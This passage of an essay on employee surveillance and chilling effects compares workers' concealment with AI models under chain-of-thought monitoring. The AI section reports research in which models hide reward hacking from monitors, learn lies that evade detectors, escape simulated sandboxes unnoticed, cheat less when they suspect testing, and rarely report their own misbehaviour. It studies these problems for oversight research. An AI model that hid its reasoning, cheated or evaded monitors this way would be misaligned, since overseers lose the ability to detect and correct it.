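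The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so they gained little by working faster. Discipline ranged from a warning to removal, although the students saw only a few warnings. The workers hid their methods largely because explaining them was a nuisance. Managers wanted data that the workers did not have, and the workers found it easier to show managers what they expected to see.

Bernstein had planned to make the lines even more visible for the second study. But as engineers were hanging a curtain between two lines, a worker remarked that the workers could be much more productive with curtains all the way round. So Bernstein randomly chose two lines, each with a day and a night shift, and enclosed them with curtains for five months. The other 28 line-shifts served as the control group.

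Before the curtains went up, the chosen lines produced an average of 216 working devices an hour, and afterwards they produced 240. The control lines went from 219 to 218. The net gain is therefore

(240 − 216) − (218 − 219) = 25 devices an hour,

or between 11% and 12%. Statistical models that allow for differences between individual lines put it lower, at about 15 to 17 devices an hour. The night shift believed the curtains were for something the day shift was doing, yet its output also rose, so the workers were probably not just responding to special attention.

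Unusually, the experiment measured real output over months, but it covered only two physical lines in one factory. The curtains also kept out interruptions and made the workers feel more like a team, so privacy from managers may account for only part of the gain. Behind the curtains, computers still recorded hourly output, and engineers could still see when a line had stopped. The experiment therefore compared monitoring only results with monitoring results while also watching people work.

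Harvard Business Review's *The Transparency Trap* (2014), a later article on Bernstein's research, adds that exposed workers sometimes stop experimenting altogether. This is worse for the employer than workers hiding their experiments, because the employer loses the improvements as well as the information.

### Control as a sign of distrust

Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, used a game to study how people respond when someone limits their choices. One player, the agent, starts with 120 points and the other, the principal, with none. The agent decides how many points x to give up, and the principal receives double that number. They end with

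agent: 120 − x, principal: 2x.

A purely selfish agent gives nothing. Before the agent chooses, however, the principal can require a minimum contribution.

When the minimum was 10 points, agents gave an average of 23 if the principal left them free and 17.5 if the principal imposed the minimum. When the minimum was 5, they gave 25 if left free and 12 if controlled. Most agents gave less when controlled. Control raised the average only when the minimum was 20, from about 17 to about 25, because it forced selfish agents to give enough extra to offset the loss of goodwill. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they had seen the decision as a sign of distrust.

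The principal in the game sets a minimum effort but never watches anyone, so the result is good evidence that distrust can reduce effort even without stress or loss of privacy. It is weak evidence about how large the effect would be at work, because the players were anonymous, met only once, and played for small stakes. A worker who depends on her wages may well resent her employer's distrust and still work just as hard. But using software to look for disloyal thoughts seems to show at least as much distrust as setting a minimum of 10 points, and it doesn't guarantee the employer any minimum effort.

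### Dissent, whistleblowing and unions

In Bernstein's factory, the suggestion boxes on every line stayed empty. Workers elsewhere keep quiet about more serious matters. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise a concern with their boss, commonly because they feared being labelled troublemakers. Software did not cause their silence, so a researcher who finds that workers under surveillance keep quiet still has to establish how much of that silence the surveillance caused.

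The clearest evidence that monitoring chills lawful behaviour concerns citizens rather than workers. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell by about 20% after June 2013, when newspapers revealed the extent of US government surveillance online. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, and few of the readers can have had anything to hide. But interest in the subjects may have been changing for other reasons, and an employer can punish someone for a remark more easily than a government can. Employees can also avoid being overheard more easily, for instance by using their own phones, so some of the apparent silence in a firm's messages may be conversation that has moved elsewhere.

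Whistleblowing is especially hard to study, because the number of reports depends on two things that monitoring might change:

reports = acts of wrongdoing × share that someone reports.

Suppose a firm has 100 acts of wrongdoing a year and staff report 40% of them, which makes 40 reports. After the firm introduces monitoring, wrongdoing falls to 80 acts, but staff report only 30% of them, which makes 24 reports. Half of the 40% fall in reports is due to staff keeping quiet, but the firm may attribute all of it to better conduct. To separate the two causes, it would need an independent count of wrongdoing, which would also reduce its need for whistleblowers. The Pentagon's polygraph tests over leaks raise the same difficulty, because a question about giving "unauthorized information" to journalists may frighten someone who wants to expose misconduct as much as someone who wants to reveal a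 military secret.

Some employers have tried to predict union activity. In 2020 Business Insider reported that the grocery chain Whole Foods was using a heat map to score its stores by their risk of unionising, based on factors such as employee loyalty and staff turnover. The company was trying to infer the intentions of groups of workers. No published evidence shows whether the map discouraged anyone from organising, and only workers who knew about it could have reacted to it.

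Workers have reason to expect a penalty for supporting a union. *No Holds Barred* (2009), a study of US union elections held from 1999 to 2003 by Kate Bronfenbrenner, a labour researcher at Cornell University, found that employers threatened to close all or part of the site in 57% of elections and fired workers in 34%. Much of her information came from union organisers, who may interpret employers' actions uncharitably. But even if the true rates were half as high, suspecting that the firm was reading her messages could be enough to stop a worker from mentioning a union in them.

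Sceptics object that a chilling effect cannot be counted directly, because it consists of things workers did not say or do. Surveys are a poor substitute, because people may exaggerate how brave they would otherwise have been, and those most afraid of their employer may refuse to answer. These problems are a good reason to distrust any precise figure for the effect at work, but a much weaker reason to think it is zero, since an employer would see no sign of the effect even if it existed.

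### Simulated activity and displayed feelings

Other workers still give the monitor signals, but change them. Near each line in Bernstein's factory, a whiteboard compared hourly output with the target. One of the students noticed that the figures were always perfect, and saw a colleague write 240 without checking the computer. When important visitors came, supervisors sent surplus workers to a rest area because the rules allowed only one person per station, and workers who normally cut the fingertips off their gloves wore intact ones.

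This is obfuscation, which means changing one's outward signals to hide a state or an act without removing it. AI models can do something similar when training penalises what they write in their reasoning.

Remote workers can simulate activity with a mouse jiggler, a device or program that moves the pointer while nobody is at the desk. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the US bank Wells Fargo had fired more than a dozen employees over claims that they had faked keyboard activity. An employer can look for such devices, but faking also makes activity a less informative signal. Suppose diligent employees register as active 90% of the time and idle ones 30%, so that a diligent employee is three times as likely to be active at any moment. If the idle ones use jigglers to reach 90%, activity no longer distinguishes the two groups, and an honest employee who stops typing to think looks less diligent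 than an idle colleague with a jiggler.

People also fake feelings. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild described how flight attendants produced the feelings their job required, which she called emotional labour. Psychologists use the term surface acting for displaying an emotion without feeling it. Workers who do this tend to have more burnout and poorer health, while those who feel what they display mostly avoid these problems.

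Many jobs required smiles before software could score them, but cameras can watch workers continuously, which a supervisor can't. In 2021, several news outlets reported that a Chinese subsidiary of Canon had installed cameras that admitted only smiling employees to rooms. Such a system can enforce an expression without inferring what anyone feels. Software that is supposed to measure feelings may have the same effect. A worker who knows that it treats a scowl as anger can stop scowling while still angry. She then has the extra work of controlling her face, and the software reports better morale even though her feelings haven't changed.

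### Studies of emotion inference

There is little research on workers whose emotions are inferred, and most of it is descriptive. For *Emotion AI at Work* (2023), Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 US workers about software that infers emotions. The workers saw it as a deep violation of privacy. The researchers concluded that such software may pressure workers to display the emotions their employers expect, and that workers may also fake emotions to keep their real ones private.

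Corvite, Roemmich, Rosenberg and Andalibi asked 395 US adults open-ended questions in *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (2023). Of these, 51% raised concerns about privacy, 36% thought employers might accept incorrect inferences at face value, 33% worried about unfair employment decisions, and 32% experienced or expected no benefit to themselves. Some of the others saw possible benefits, for instance if an employer used the inferences to notice and support people who were struggling. One participant with several health conditions thought that knowing about the analysis would itself damage their mental health.

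Unlike the correlations in the meta-analyses, these studies show what workers fear and why, but they don't show how common each reaction would be in a workplace that introduced the software. Many participants were imagining a system they had never worked under. People who dislike the idea may get used to the system, or may find it worse than they expected. Neither study compared workers' output, complaints or resignations with those of a similar group whose employer did not infer emotions.

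The findings on stress from monitoring conduct probably also apply to monitoring inner states. In the 2020 analysis, monitored workers felt a greater invasion of privacy (.34, from only four samples). Ravid and colleagues, like Ball, consider the monitoring of thoughts, feelings and physiology the most invasive kind, so it might also be more stressful. Ravid and colleagues found no significant difference in stress between the targets of monitoring they could compare, but with so few studies they could easily have missed a real one.

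The gains in performance from monitoring work are much less likely to carry over to monitoring thoughts and feelings. When an employer assesses a call-centre worker's calls more often, she learns which parts of the job to improve. An anger score gives her little to work on except her expression. Monitoring for fatigue is closer to the kind that helps workers improve, because a tired driver can take a break and drive more safely.

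Bernstein's results apply only partly to inferring thoughts and feelings. The workers he studied could hide a shortcut by not using it for a minute. People can similarly suppress a scowl or hold back an angry message, but they can hardly control their pulse or brain signals. Workers who cannot control a signal may instead avoid situations that produce it, such as a difficult conversation with a manager, or refuse to wear the sensor if they are in a position to. A firm that switched from analyzing messages to measuring bodily signals might therefore find less faking and more avoidance, but nobody has yet compared the two.

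## How models change when their reasoning is watched or penalized

A mere rumour that software scores messages for resentment may change what the engineer writes. Whether monitoring changes what the firm's AI agent writes depends on how the developer uses the monitor. The developer can read the chain of thought and do nothing more, tell the model that a monitor reads it, or train the model on what the monitor finds. People call all three monitoring, but they affect the model very differently.

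### Reading, telling and training

A monitor that only reads a copy of an agent's reasoning does not affect what the agent writes, because it does not change the model's input or weights. The agent may guess from its surroundings that it is being monitored, but it would make the same guess if nobody were reading.

Telling a model "A monitor reviews your reasoning" can change what it writes, as any instruction can, but the effect ends with the session. Training changes the model's weights, so its effect persists in every later session, including unmonitored ones.

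Reading a model's reasoning can unintentionally become training. If a developer reads the reasoning of ten trial versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest warnings, it has selected for few warnings without penalising any reasoning.

### What a penalty on reasoning rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. To discourage cheating, a developer might subtract a penalty whenever a monitor flags the reasoning:

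R = T − λF.

Here R is the reward, T is 1 if the agent's work passes the tests and 0 if it fails, F is 1 if the monitor flags the chain of thought and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose that on a hard coding task honest work passes 40% of the time and cheating always passes. With λ set to 1, the average rewards might look like this:

| What the agent does | Passes the tests | Monitor flags the reasoning | Average reward |
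|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 40% | 0% | 0.40 |
| Cheats and says so in its reasoning | 100% | 95% | 0.05 |
| Cheats, with reasoning that looks harmless | 100% | 10% | 0.90 |

Without the penalty, open cheating would earn 1.00. With it, open cheating earns the least of the three options. An agent that cheats openly can now raise its reward by working honestly, as the developer hoped, but it can raise it more by cheating with harmless-looking reasoning.

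A bigger penalty may not help. With λ at 10, hidden cheating earns 1 − 10 × 0.10 = 0. But if the monitor also wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, honest work earns even less, 0.40 − 10 × 0.05 = −0.10. If some kind of reasoning never triggers the monitor, cheating with that reasoning earns the full 1.00 regardless of the penalty.

The formula has no term for actual cheating, so an agent that has stopped planning to cheat gets the same credit as one that has only stopped writing its plans down. Chance partly determines which one a developer gets, because training can only strengthen behaviour that turns up in the model's attempts.

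### The first demonstration and what followed

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) first demonstrated the problem in a reasoning model. They let a monitor read the model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning and penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat. They also separately checked whether the model had cheated, and used this information only to evaluate the outcome. Cundy and Gleave (2025), summarising the result in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, write that the model's chain of thought changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. Researchers call this obfuscated reward hacking, because the model keeps cheating but its reasoning no longer reveals it.

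Without the separate check for cheating, a developer would have seen the monitor's warnings fall and might have concluded that the model had stopped cheating. An employer who sees fewer whistleblowing reports after introducing surveillance can make the same mistake and conclude that misconduct has fallen.

Later research supports the finding that training directly against a monitor can make reasoning less monitorable. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) cites four papers as evidence for this, including the one by Baker and colleagues. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) deliberately reduced monitorability to test a way of restoring it.

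Developers can penalise a model's reasoning without meaning to, and a small amount of this pressure may do little visible harm. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make models harder to monitor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites an Anthropic disclosure of training that also put pressure on a model's reasoning.

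### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave studied a less direct pressure, in which a lie detector helps reviewers decide which answers to reward. They built about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an assistant can see a log showing that its company's app recommended unsuitable content to children. The finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The assistant admits the incident in the truthful answer and denies it in the deceptive one.

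The researchers assumed that cheap reviewers prefer the deceptive answer because they cannot tell it is false. They trained a probe on 5% of the examples to detect lies from the model's activations. When the probe flags an answer, a more expensive reviewer who can recognise the lie takes over. The researchers simulated these reviewers with fixed rewards of 2 for a lie the probe misses, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie it catches.

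If the detector catches a share s of all lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns on average

2(1 − s) − s = 2 − 3s.

Lying earns more on average than the 1 point for honesty only if the detector catches less than a third of the lies. When the researchers used a detector that caught 57% of lies, indiscriminate lying would have earned only about 0.3 points per answer, yet the trained model lied in 93% of its answers. It had learned to tell the kinds of lies the detector missed, so the detector's 57% average no longer applied.

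The models were trained with GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes the best-scoring ones more likely. They became overwhelmingly deceptive when the lie detector caught less than roughly 70% to 75% of lies. When the detector caught 95%, only 8% of the trained model's answers were lies.

Models trained with DPO lied in less than 25% of cases at realistic detection rates. DPO trains on fixed pairs of answers, so these models could not generate their own lies during training and learn which ones scored well.

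Cundy and Gleave also varied a second penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from an honest starting version. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one left the model mostly telling undetected lies. When the detector caught about 90%, the penalty's strength mattered much less.

Cundy and Gleave conclude that training with a lie detector can produce honest models, and that it is safest when the detector catches more than 90% of lies, the training method allows little exploration, and the model stays close to an honest one. This suggests that training against a monitor does not always backfire.

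The honesty may not hold with more capable models, however. GRPO scores answers with a reward model, a program that learns the reviewers' preferences from examples. With an accurate detector, few undetected lies remained among the examples, so the reward model did not learn to score them highly. A more powerful reward model generally led to more deception at the same detection rate. The researchers expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, so a detector that is accurate enough today might not be for them.

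Many of the deceptive models' lies scored below the detector's threshold but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though with more false positives.

The experiment used one set of examples and a fairly small model, Llama-3.1-8B, that had already received some honesty training. The detector evaluated each answer using the original model's activations, not those of the model being trained. The results therefore concern wording that gets past a probe, and leave open whether a model under this pressure would learn to change its own activations.

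### How well models can control their reasoning

A model that can reshape its chain of thought on request might also be able to reshape it to evade a monitor. Researchers therefore measure controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase letters or avoid certain words.

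The models complied with the instructions in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. They understood the instructions, because they often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking them and then continued. Larger models complied somewhat more often, and models that reasoned for longer complied less often. In one small model, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut controllability by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that time, but said it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

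OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, compares models on chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Because the chains are of similar length, Astra's generally shorter reasoning cannot explain much of the gap.

AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although 凤凰网 reports that they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use, without such instructions.

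*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) looked for a connection between a model's ability to leave things out of its reasoning and its tendency to do so. The researchers trained a small open model to adopt requested personas in its reasoning, which also made it better at following instructions it had not practised, such as avoiding a word. They then tested whether it left out evidence a monitor would need when nobody had asked it to hide anything, and found that greater control came with lower monitorability. A developer could therefore make a model less monitorable while only trying to make it better at following instructions.

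Some kinds of control a model has over its reasoning appear to be harmless. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared twelve models and found that the ability to suppress content sometimes went with lower monitorability, while the ability to add content or change style mostly went with higher monitorability. A single controllability score combines these abilities, so a rise in it is less alarming if it comes from, say, better compliance with requests for lowercase letters.

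AISI also tested how well models could evade a monitor that checked their actions but not their reasoning. It told the models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The model still refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

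### What models do when they expect a monitor

In OpenAI's March study, telling models that a monitor was reading their reasoning raised their controllability slightly but noticeably. Astra reacts more strongly. When researchers told it about a monitor, it shortened its reasoning, especially when carrying out a forbidden task. The system card also describes cases in which Astra tried to evade a monitor merely because it knew about one, which GPT-5.6 Sol had not done. But when OpenAI gave Astra a hidden mathematical task that required written reasoning, a monitor that saw Astra's reasoning and actions always detected the task.

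Models increasingly suspect they are being tested even when nobody tells them. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one AISI test, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Suspicion does not always lead models to hide their reasoning. Google DeepMind, quoted by Davies and Bearman, describes Argon's reasoning as "free of spontaneous obfuscation".

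A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than it otherwise would. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reported adding a sentence to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison uses only one task.

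If the result holds more widely, a test could show a model cheating in 7% of cases when it would cheat in 34% of similar cases it believed were real. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says models should have "evaluation invariance", meaning that they behave the same whether or not they believe they are being tested.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks for this consistency. In its own audit of Mythos 5.2, a reviewer with access to the model's internal signals judged that awareness of being tested had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. This figure doesn't show which way the choices shifted or by how much, as cheema objects.

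*Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether models would report their own misbehaviour when given tools for reporting it to human or AI monitors. On average, the models did so in about 16% of the cases that warranted it, and never when the misbehaviour was severe. Stronger instructions made them use the tools more, but they still did not report severe misbehaviour. When they did report, they chose the least strict monitor.

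### Decline without a penalty

Models can become harder to monitor even if nobody penalises their reasoning. OpenAI's November 2026 study of the model lifecycle examined how initial training, architecture, reinforcement learning and data written by other models affect two indirect measures of monitorability: how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and controllability.

The quality of the initial training is usually measured by perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token. For a text of T tokens it is

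exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10, so better prediction means lower perplexity. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity could solve harder problems without written reasoning. A plausible explanation is that a model has to predict each token within a fixed number of layers, so getting better at prediction means fitting more computation into those layers.

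In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence of the same relationship and called on every leading developer to publish it for its own models.

OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. In March, it had found that reinforcement learning reduced controllability in a small model trained on mathematics. The effect may depend on what the training rewards. Training on mathematics does little to reward a model for following instructions about how it reasons, whereas practice at following other elaborate instructions might well carry over to these.

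OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, because a model that can reason silently or reshape its text may still write down what a monitor needs. But the study suggests a developer who never penalises reasoning could still lose much of their ability to monitor it.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitors reading a model's reasoning could miss what had influenced its behaviour, even on tasks where the model needed to reason in writing. Its experiments covered only harmless behaviour in models of up to 31 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

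### Training that makes reasoning more informative

Some kinds of training instead make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Xiong and colleagues trained two small open models with rewards only for correct answers and proper formatting. In the first 300 steps, the monitorability score g-mean² rose by an average of 0.06 to 0.17, depending on the subject. Over the next 500 steps the gains were smaller, and in models trained on mathematics the score fell by 0.04.

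Practice at following instructions helped most. Adding a final stage of this practice to models trained on other subjects raised the best score from 0.54 to 0.64 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.57 in the other. This is a little surprising, because one might also expect such practice to make reasoning more controllable.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more predictable responses and closer attention to the prompt. They found little sign that the models relied more on their written reasoning. The models became easier to monitor, but their written reasoning may not have become a better account of how they reached their answers.

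Bakker and Anwar, with two co-authors, instead trained for monitorability directly. They rewarded reasoning for being informative about the model's output, using a quantity called mutual information:

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z).

X is the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output, and H the uncertainty in bits. Suppose someone who reads only the prompt thinks the agent is equally likely to send the design files or hold them back. Her uncertainty is one bit. If reading the reasoning too always lets her predict the outcome with 90% confidence, and she is right 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning has supplied about 0.53 bits of information.

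The reward needs no monitor and no examples of misconduct, so it gives the model nothing in particular to avoid writing. Bakker and Anwar tested it on models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through pressure to write briefly, training against a monitor, or training on synthetic documents. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that the method substantially restored monitorability in all three cases. In models that had not been made less monitorable, it also made unsafe answers easier to predict from the reasoning.

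*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) proposes the same kind of reward and identifies a limit. Let Y be the property the monitor cares about, such as whether an action is harmful. The information splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

The monitor needs only the first part, but training could raise the total by raising the second. An agent's reasoning might predict every word of its email without revealing that the address belongs to a competitor. In the paper's experiments, monitors were generally more accurate when mutual information was higher, so this limit may matter less in practice than in theory. Neither paper shows whether the method would keep a model as capable as Astra monitorable.

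### Concealment in workers and in models

A worker who conceals something usually foresees a penalty, perhaps without ever having seen anyone punished, but a model can be trained into concealment without foreseeing anything. Cundy and Gleave's models learned to produce lies that the detector missed because those answers scored well, and this would have happened even if nothing in the network represented a detector.

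Concealment that began this way can still become an intention in the functional sense, meaning a state that organises the agent's other steps towards a goal. If a model writes briefly only when it knows of a monitor and is doing something forbidden, it is adjusting its text to its reader. Astra's behaviour in OpenAI's tests looks more like this than like a habit of always writing briefly, though it doesn't follow that the model fears anything.

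The analogy with chilling effects is closest when someone tells a model that it is being monitored. The model then reacts within the session, as a worker would, whether or not the statement is true. The overseer also sees fewer warnings in both cases. Workers who stop writing to each other on the firm's system may talk on their own phones instead, and reasoning that disappears from a model's chain of thought may continue in its activations, to the extent that the model can reason without writing.

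The comparison with workers is weaker for training. Rumours of a penalty can silence a worker, but a penalty in training affects only a model that has received it. Bakker and Anwar's models are a partial exception, because reading synthetic documents made their reasoning less monitorable without any penalty on it. Silence also harms different parties. The engineer is harmed when she cannot complain about her manager, whereas losing an agent's candid reasoning harms its overseers, and harms the agent only if it has interests of its own.

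Calling a model chilled should therefore require more than shorter reasoning. A chilled model would be one that leaves out permissible reasoning, or avoids permissible actions, because it expects a monitor or because training penalised something similar. Permissible reasoning might include a doubt about an instruction, a question about whether an action is allowed, or a forbidden option that the model considers and rejects. Researchers could give a model the same innocent tasks with and without a notice about monitoring and compare how often such reasoning appears:

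chill = P(permissible reasoning | no notice) − P(permissible reasoning | notice).

If a model voices a doubt about an unfamiliar address in 60% of sessions without a notice that its reasoning is monitored, and in 35% with one, the notice reduces how often it voices that doubt by 25 percentage points. To measure the effect of a penalty in training, researchers could compare versions of the model from before and after the penalty.

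Fable 5.2 cheated less when it learned that a benchmark was measuring its behaviour, which is deterrence, at least for the length of the test. Astra shortened its reasoning most when it was doing something forbidden, which is closer to obfuscation. OpenAI found, according to 凤凰网, that its agents write much less when they know they are being monitored. That could reflect deterrence, obfuscation or chilling. To tell which, researchers would have to examine what the agents left out in sessions where they did nothing wrong.

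If a penalty stopped a model from writing down thoughts of cheating that it doesn't act on, the monitor would give fewer false alarms. The developer could therefore easily overlook the change, and would no longer know how often the model had come close to cheating.

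## When inferring a worker's inner states is justified

The engineer's employer has good reason to worry about the copied designs, but that does not settle whether it may try to find out what she intends. Philosophers, courts and legislators have mostly approached this question with a set of tests. The information must be relevant to her job, and the employer must have a legitimate aim. The method must work, there must be no less intrusive method available, and the harm must be proportionate to the benefit. She should know about the monitoring and perhaps agree to it. Some writers think a method could pass every test and still be wrong because it intrudes on her mind.

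### Relevance to the job

The philosopher George Brenkert gave an early version of the relevance test in *Privacy, Polygraphs and Work* (1981). He argued that an employer buys particular services, so it is entitled to know only whether someone will perform them acceptably. A bank may ask a prospective cashier whether she has ever embezzled money, but not whether she is happily married. Brenkert also objected to using a polygraph even when the question is relevant, because the examiner takes the answer from bodily reactions the cashier cannot control, so she loses her say in what she reveals.

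Almost anything can be made relevant to work, because most feelings affect it a little. An unhappy marriage, for example, may distract the cashier. One way to narrow the test is to require a direct connection to the job. In Finland, according to Suomi.fi's *Data protection and privacy at work*, employers may record and process only data directly relevant to the employment. Drowsiness passes this test for a driver because it impairs driving whatever the driver decides to do. The engineer's resentment is a doubtful case because it harms the firm only if she acts on it.

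Relevance is also a reason to avoid methods that collect too much. The Congressional Research Service (1985) pointed out that a polygraph can yield information that other checks would not, and that this information may be wrong yet stay in a worker's file and keep her from getting later jobs. Managers at the clothing chain H&M's Nuremberg site kept details of employees' health and family problems, a practice discovered because the files were accidentally left accessible on a network drive. Gelman and colleagues recount that a German data protection authority fined the company about 35 million euros.

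### A legitimate aim

In *Just Surveillance*, Macnish (2014) draws most of the other tests from the just war tradition, which addresses when a state may go to war and how it may fight. Seven principles concern the decision to monitor: just cause, correct intention, proper authority, last resort, declaration, chance of success and proportionality. Two more concern the methods, which must be proportionate and discriminate between legitimate and illegitimate targets. He thinks surveillance that meets all nine is justified, though he considers proper authority desirable but not strictly necessary.

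Macnish accepts that being monitored is nothing like being bombed, and claims only that similar questions apply to both. Miller argues in *Rethinking the Just Intelligence Theory of National Security Intelligence Collection and Analysis* that just-war principles do not transfer well to intelligence work. This objection is a problem for anyone who accepts the list of tests because it comes from just-war theory, but it matters less for the individual tests, which one can defend without mentioning war.

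An aim is legitimate if it protects an interest that the employer is entitled to protect. Persson and Hansson's *Privacy at Work* distinguishes the interests of the employer, the employee, and third parties such as customers and fellow workers. Hewlett-Packard monitored employees' phone conversations to find the source of a leak. Macnish thinks the company had a just cause if the leak was purely commercial, but not if the leaker was exposing malpractice. Even with a just cause, monitoring the whole workforce to find one person might have been disproportionate.

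Macnish also requires that the stated aim be the real one. This is hard to check, since it means inferring the employer's intention. Changes in how the employer uses the data are some evidence. Gelman and colleagues describe a tool at Barclays that at first gave the bank's leaders anonymous figures on time spent working, and later let them track individuals. A bad motive also does not obviously make useful monitoring wrong. A railway that installs fatigue sensors only to lower its insurance premiums may save as many passengers as one that installs them for safety.

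### Effectiveness

Monitoring that cannot achieve its aim does harm without any benefit. As Macnish notes, any information it yields will be irrelevant to that aim, which casts doubt on whether the aim was the real one. Emotion recognition from faces does badly on this test because people usually don't scowl when they are angry. A method that is effective for one purpose can also be useless for another. For example, a drowsiness sensor would not help find leakers.

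An inaccurate method might still be effective if it frightens people into behaving well or admitting what they have done, as polygraphs sometimes do. But this works only while workers overestimate the polygraph's accuracy. An employer that told them how often it errs would lose much of the benefit, so this defense of the polygraph depends on keeping workers misinformed.

### Necessity

If two methods would serve the aim equally well, the employer should use the less intrusive one. In the engineer's case, somebody can ask the legal department whether the firm has a new patent lawyer. This would take a few minutes and reveal nothing about her state of mind. The Congressional Research Service noted in 1985 that a polygraph was cheaper than an extensive background search. That explains why employers liked it, but low cost alone does not make a method necessary.

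Requiring monitoring to be a last resort can defeat its purpose. Macnish points out that trying a gentler method first may alert the suspect, who can then hide the evidence. If the security staff ask the engineer about the address and she is guilty, she may delete the draft and send the files some other way. The employer therefore shouldn't have to try every alternative first. A more reasonable test is whether any less intrusive method was likely to work, given what the employer knew at the time.

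### Proportionality

Even the least harmful method that works may do more harm than the aim is worth. Macnish gives the example of an employer that hacks into an email account to catch someone stealing paper clips, which seems much harder to justify than hacking into one to catch a foreign spy.

The harm includes more than false alarms. As before, b is the base rate, s the monitor's sensitivity, f its false positive rate, H the harm prevented by each catch and C the cost of each false alarm. Let M be the harm that monitoring does to every worker, flagged or not, through stress and loss of privacy. On average, the monitoring does more good than harm if

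b × s × H > (1 − b) × f × C + M.

Suppose one worker in 1,000 is a threat, the monitor catches 80% of threats and flags 16% of innocent workers, H is 10,000 and C is 10. The benefit is then 8 per worker, and the harm from false alarms is about 1.6 per worker. The monitoring is worthwhile if M is 5 but not if M is 7. A modest harm to every worker can therefore determine whether monitoring is worthwhile, even if false alarms do little harm.

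Targeting raises the benefit in the same calculation. If the employer monitors only a group in which one worker in 100 is a threat, the benefit rises to 80 per worker while the cost hardly changes. Macnish's principle of discrimination similarly requires the employer to focus on people it has grounds to suspect. Innocent people may still come under suspicion, and Macnish thinks the decision to monitor them should be judged on the evidence available beforehand, not on what the monitoring found.

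Nobody can confidently measure H and M in the same units. Macnish (2015) argues in *An Eye for an Eye* that only certain benefits and harms belong in the calculation. For example, a manager's enjoyment of office gossip presumably should not count as a benefit of reading workers' messages. Adding up harms and benefits also allows small gains to many shareholders to outweigh a large harm to a few workers. Arnet (2026) notes in *Employee Monitoring and Your New AI Supervisor* that trading dignity for productivity is dubious from the start under an ethics based on respect for persons.

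A different objection, from *The teleological account of proportional surveillance*, is that proportionality is redundant because a theory of justified surveillance needs only a necessity condition. If necessity means choosing the best option overall, and doing nothing is one of the options, it already rules out monitoring that does more harm than good. But courts and companies usually take necessity to mean the least intrusive way of achieving a given aim. In that narrower sense, hacking the email account might be necessary to catch the paper-clip thief, and only proportionality would forbid it.

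### Notice

A worker who knows about monitoring can object to it, correct its mistakes and keep her private life off the firm's systems. Secret monitoring removes these protections and lets an employer avoid defending what it does.

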